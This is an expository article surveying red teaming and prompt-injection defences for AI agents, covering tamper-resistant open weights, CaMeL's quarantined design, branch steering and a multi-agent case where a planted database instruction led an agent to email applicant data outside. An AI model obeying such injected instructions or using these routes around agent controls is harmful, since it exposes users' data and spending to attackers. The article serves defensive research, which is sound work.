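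Researchers have tried to make open weights resist tampering, so that further training can't restore a harmful ability. Rando and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can always edit them, so the test is whether an edit can add something dangerous without ruining the rest of the model. This is harder to test than resistance to prompts, because the attacker can change both the prompt and the model. Attacks have already broken many of the proposed defences.

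A more promising idea is to ensure that the model never has the dangerous knowledge, because no jailbreak can extract knowledge the model lacks. But removing knowledge after training is hard to verify. A model may be unable to state a fact that its weights still contain, and a little extra training may let it state that fact again.

The important red teaming of open-weight models therefore has to happen before release, and it should include attackers who retrain the model. Testing after release can be useful for warning people about what the model can do and for helping the developer improve the next one.

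### Harm outside the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams look for flaws in finished models and neglect the systems around them. It proposes that red teams also challenge plans, as in the original war games, from the first idea for a product until its retirement. A red team could ask whether the product needs AI at all, or whether users will trust it too much. It should include people who know about law, ethics and the area where the product will be used.

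Testing a model alone cannot find weaknesses in the software around it. Suppose a library's reading app uses the model that won't reveal how detective novels end. The model might withstand every jailbreak while the app's search box displays the last page of the novel. In a real case, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on two ordinary software flaws outside the model.

The main difficulty with this broader red teaming is knowing when to stop. A team can't measure whether a product should exist the way it can measure how often a jailbreak works. A model developer also can't examine every app that other companies will build. It seems reasonable for the developer to test the model and its own products, and for each company that builds on the model to test its own apps, although smaller companies may not have the skills.

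### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Other fields of security have sometimes ended the cycle of attack and repair by changing the design. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as a search box, and the database runs it. Filters for malicious commands didn't solve this problem, but fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text did, because the database then always treats the text as data.

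CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each action.

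Suppose a user asks an agent to find the restaurant a friend recommended in an email and book a table. The privileged model writes a short program that opens the email, has the quarantined model extract the restaurant's name, and books the table. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passport, the agent won't do it, however the instruction is worded, because the program has no step for forwarding anything. This is closer to a cryptographic guarantee than anything a red team can provide, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

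CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded.

Even with this guarantee, the email could name the wrong restaurant. An attacker can also exploit choices already in the plan. If the plan is to buy a camera when its price is below $200, a web page with a false price can trigger the purchase. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which a fake button can be enough to steer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do with data, which should reduce the damage.

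Some attacks don't involve an action. Hidden text in a hotel review might make the quarantined model write a glowing summary, and CaMeL isn't designed to prevent this. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, whose error handling makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

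*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) points out that such designs make an agent much less useful for tasks where untrusted text should determine the next step, such as dealing with whatever is in the inbox. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, but users may approve out of habit.

Combining secure agents can also produce an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

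Their solution sends instructions and data separately and has the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the new version. The zero alone is weak evidence, because the attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 also scored zero without CaMeL. The better evidence is that the new design blocks the route that every remaining attack had used. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, and the new version reduced it slightly more.

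Few people have tested such designs against adaptive attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a small test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against rules that a language model writes and updates. Progent reduced the success rate of standard injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to make the rule-writing model too permissive succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the testers used one handwritten attack on a small model, and disguising the injection may have made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

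None of this helps much with jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A user can also split a dangerous question into harmless ones, and no label on the data shows which ones belong together. This is a problem for a view that Rando and colleagues discuss, that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than attacks on image classifiers because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context.

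For prompt injection, secure design could still greatly reduce repeated testing, because a red team wouldn't need to try thousands of wordings against a step that the design has removed. The team could instead check whether the interpreter enforces its rules and whether each piece of data has the right label. Failures in either are closer to ordinary software bugs, which engineers can often fix permanently. But the label will still be wrong if a user pastes text from a malicious web page into the request.
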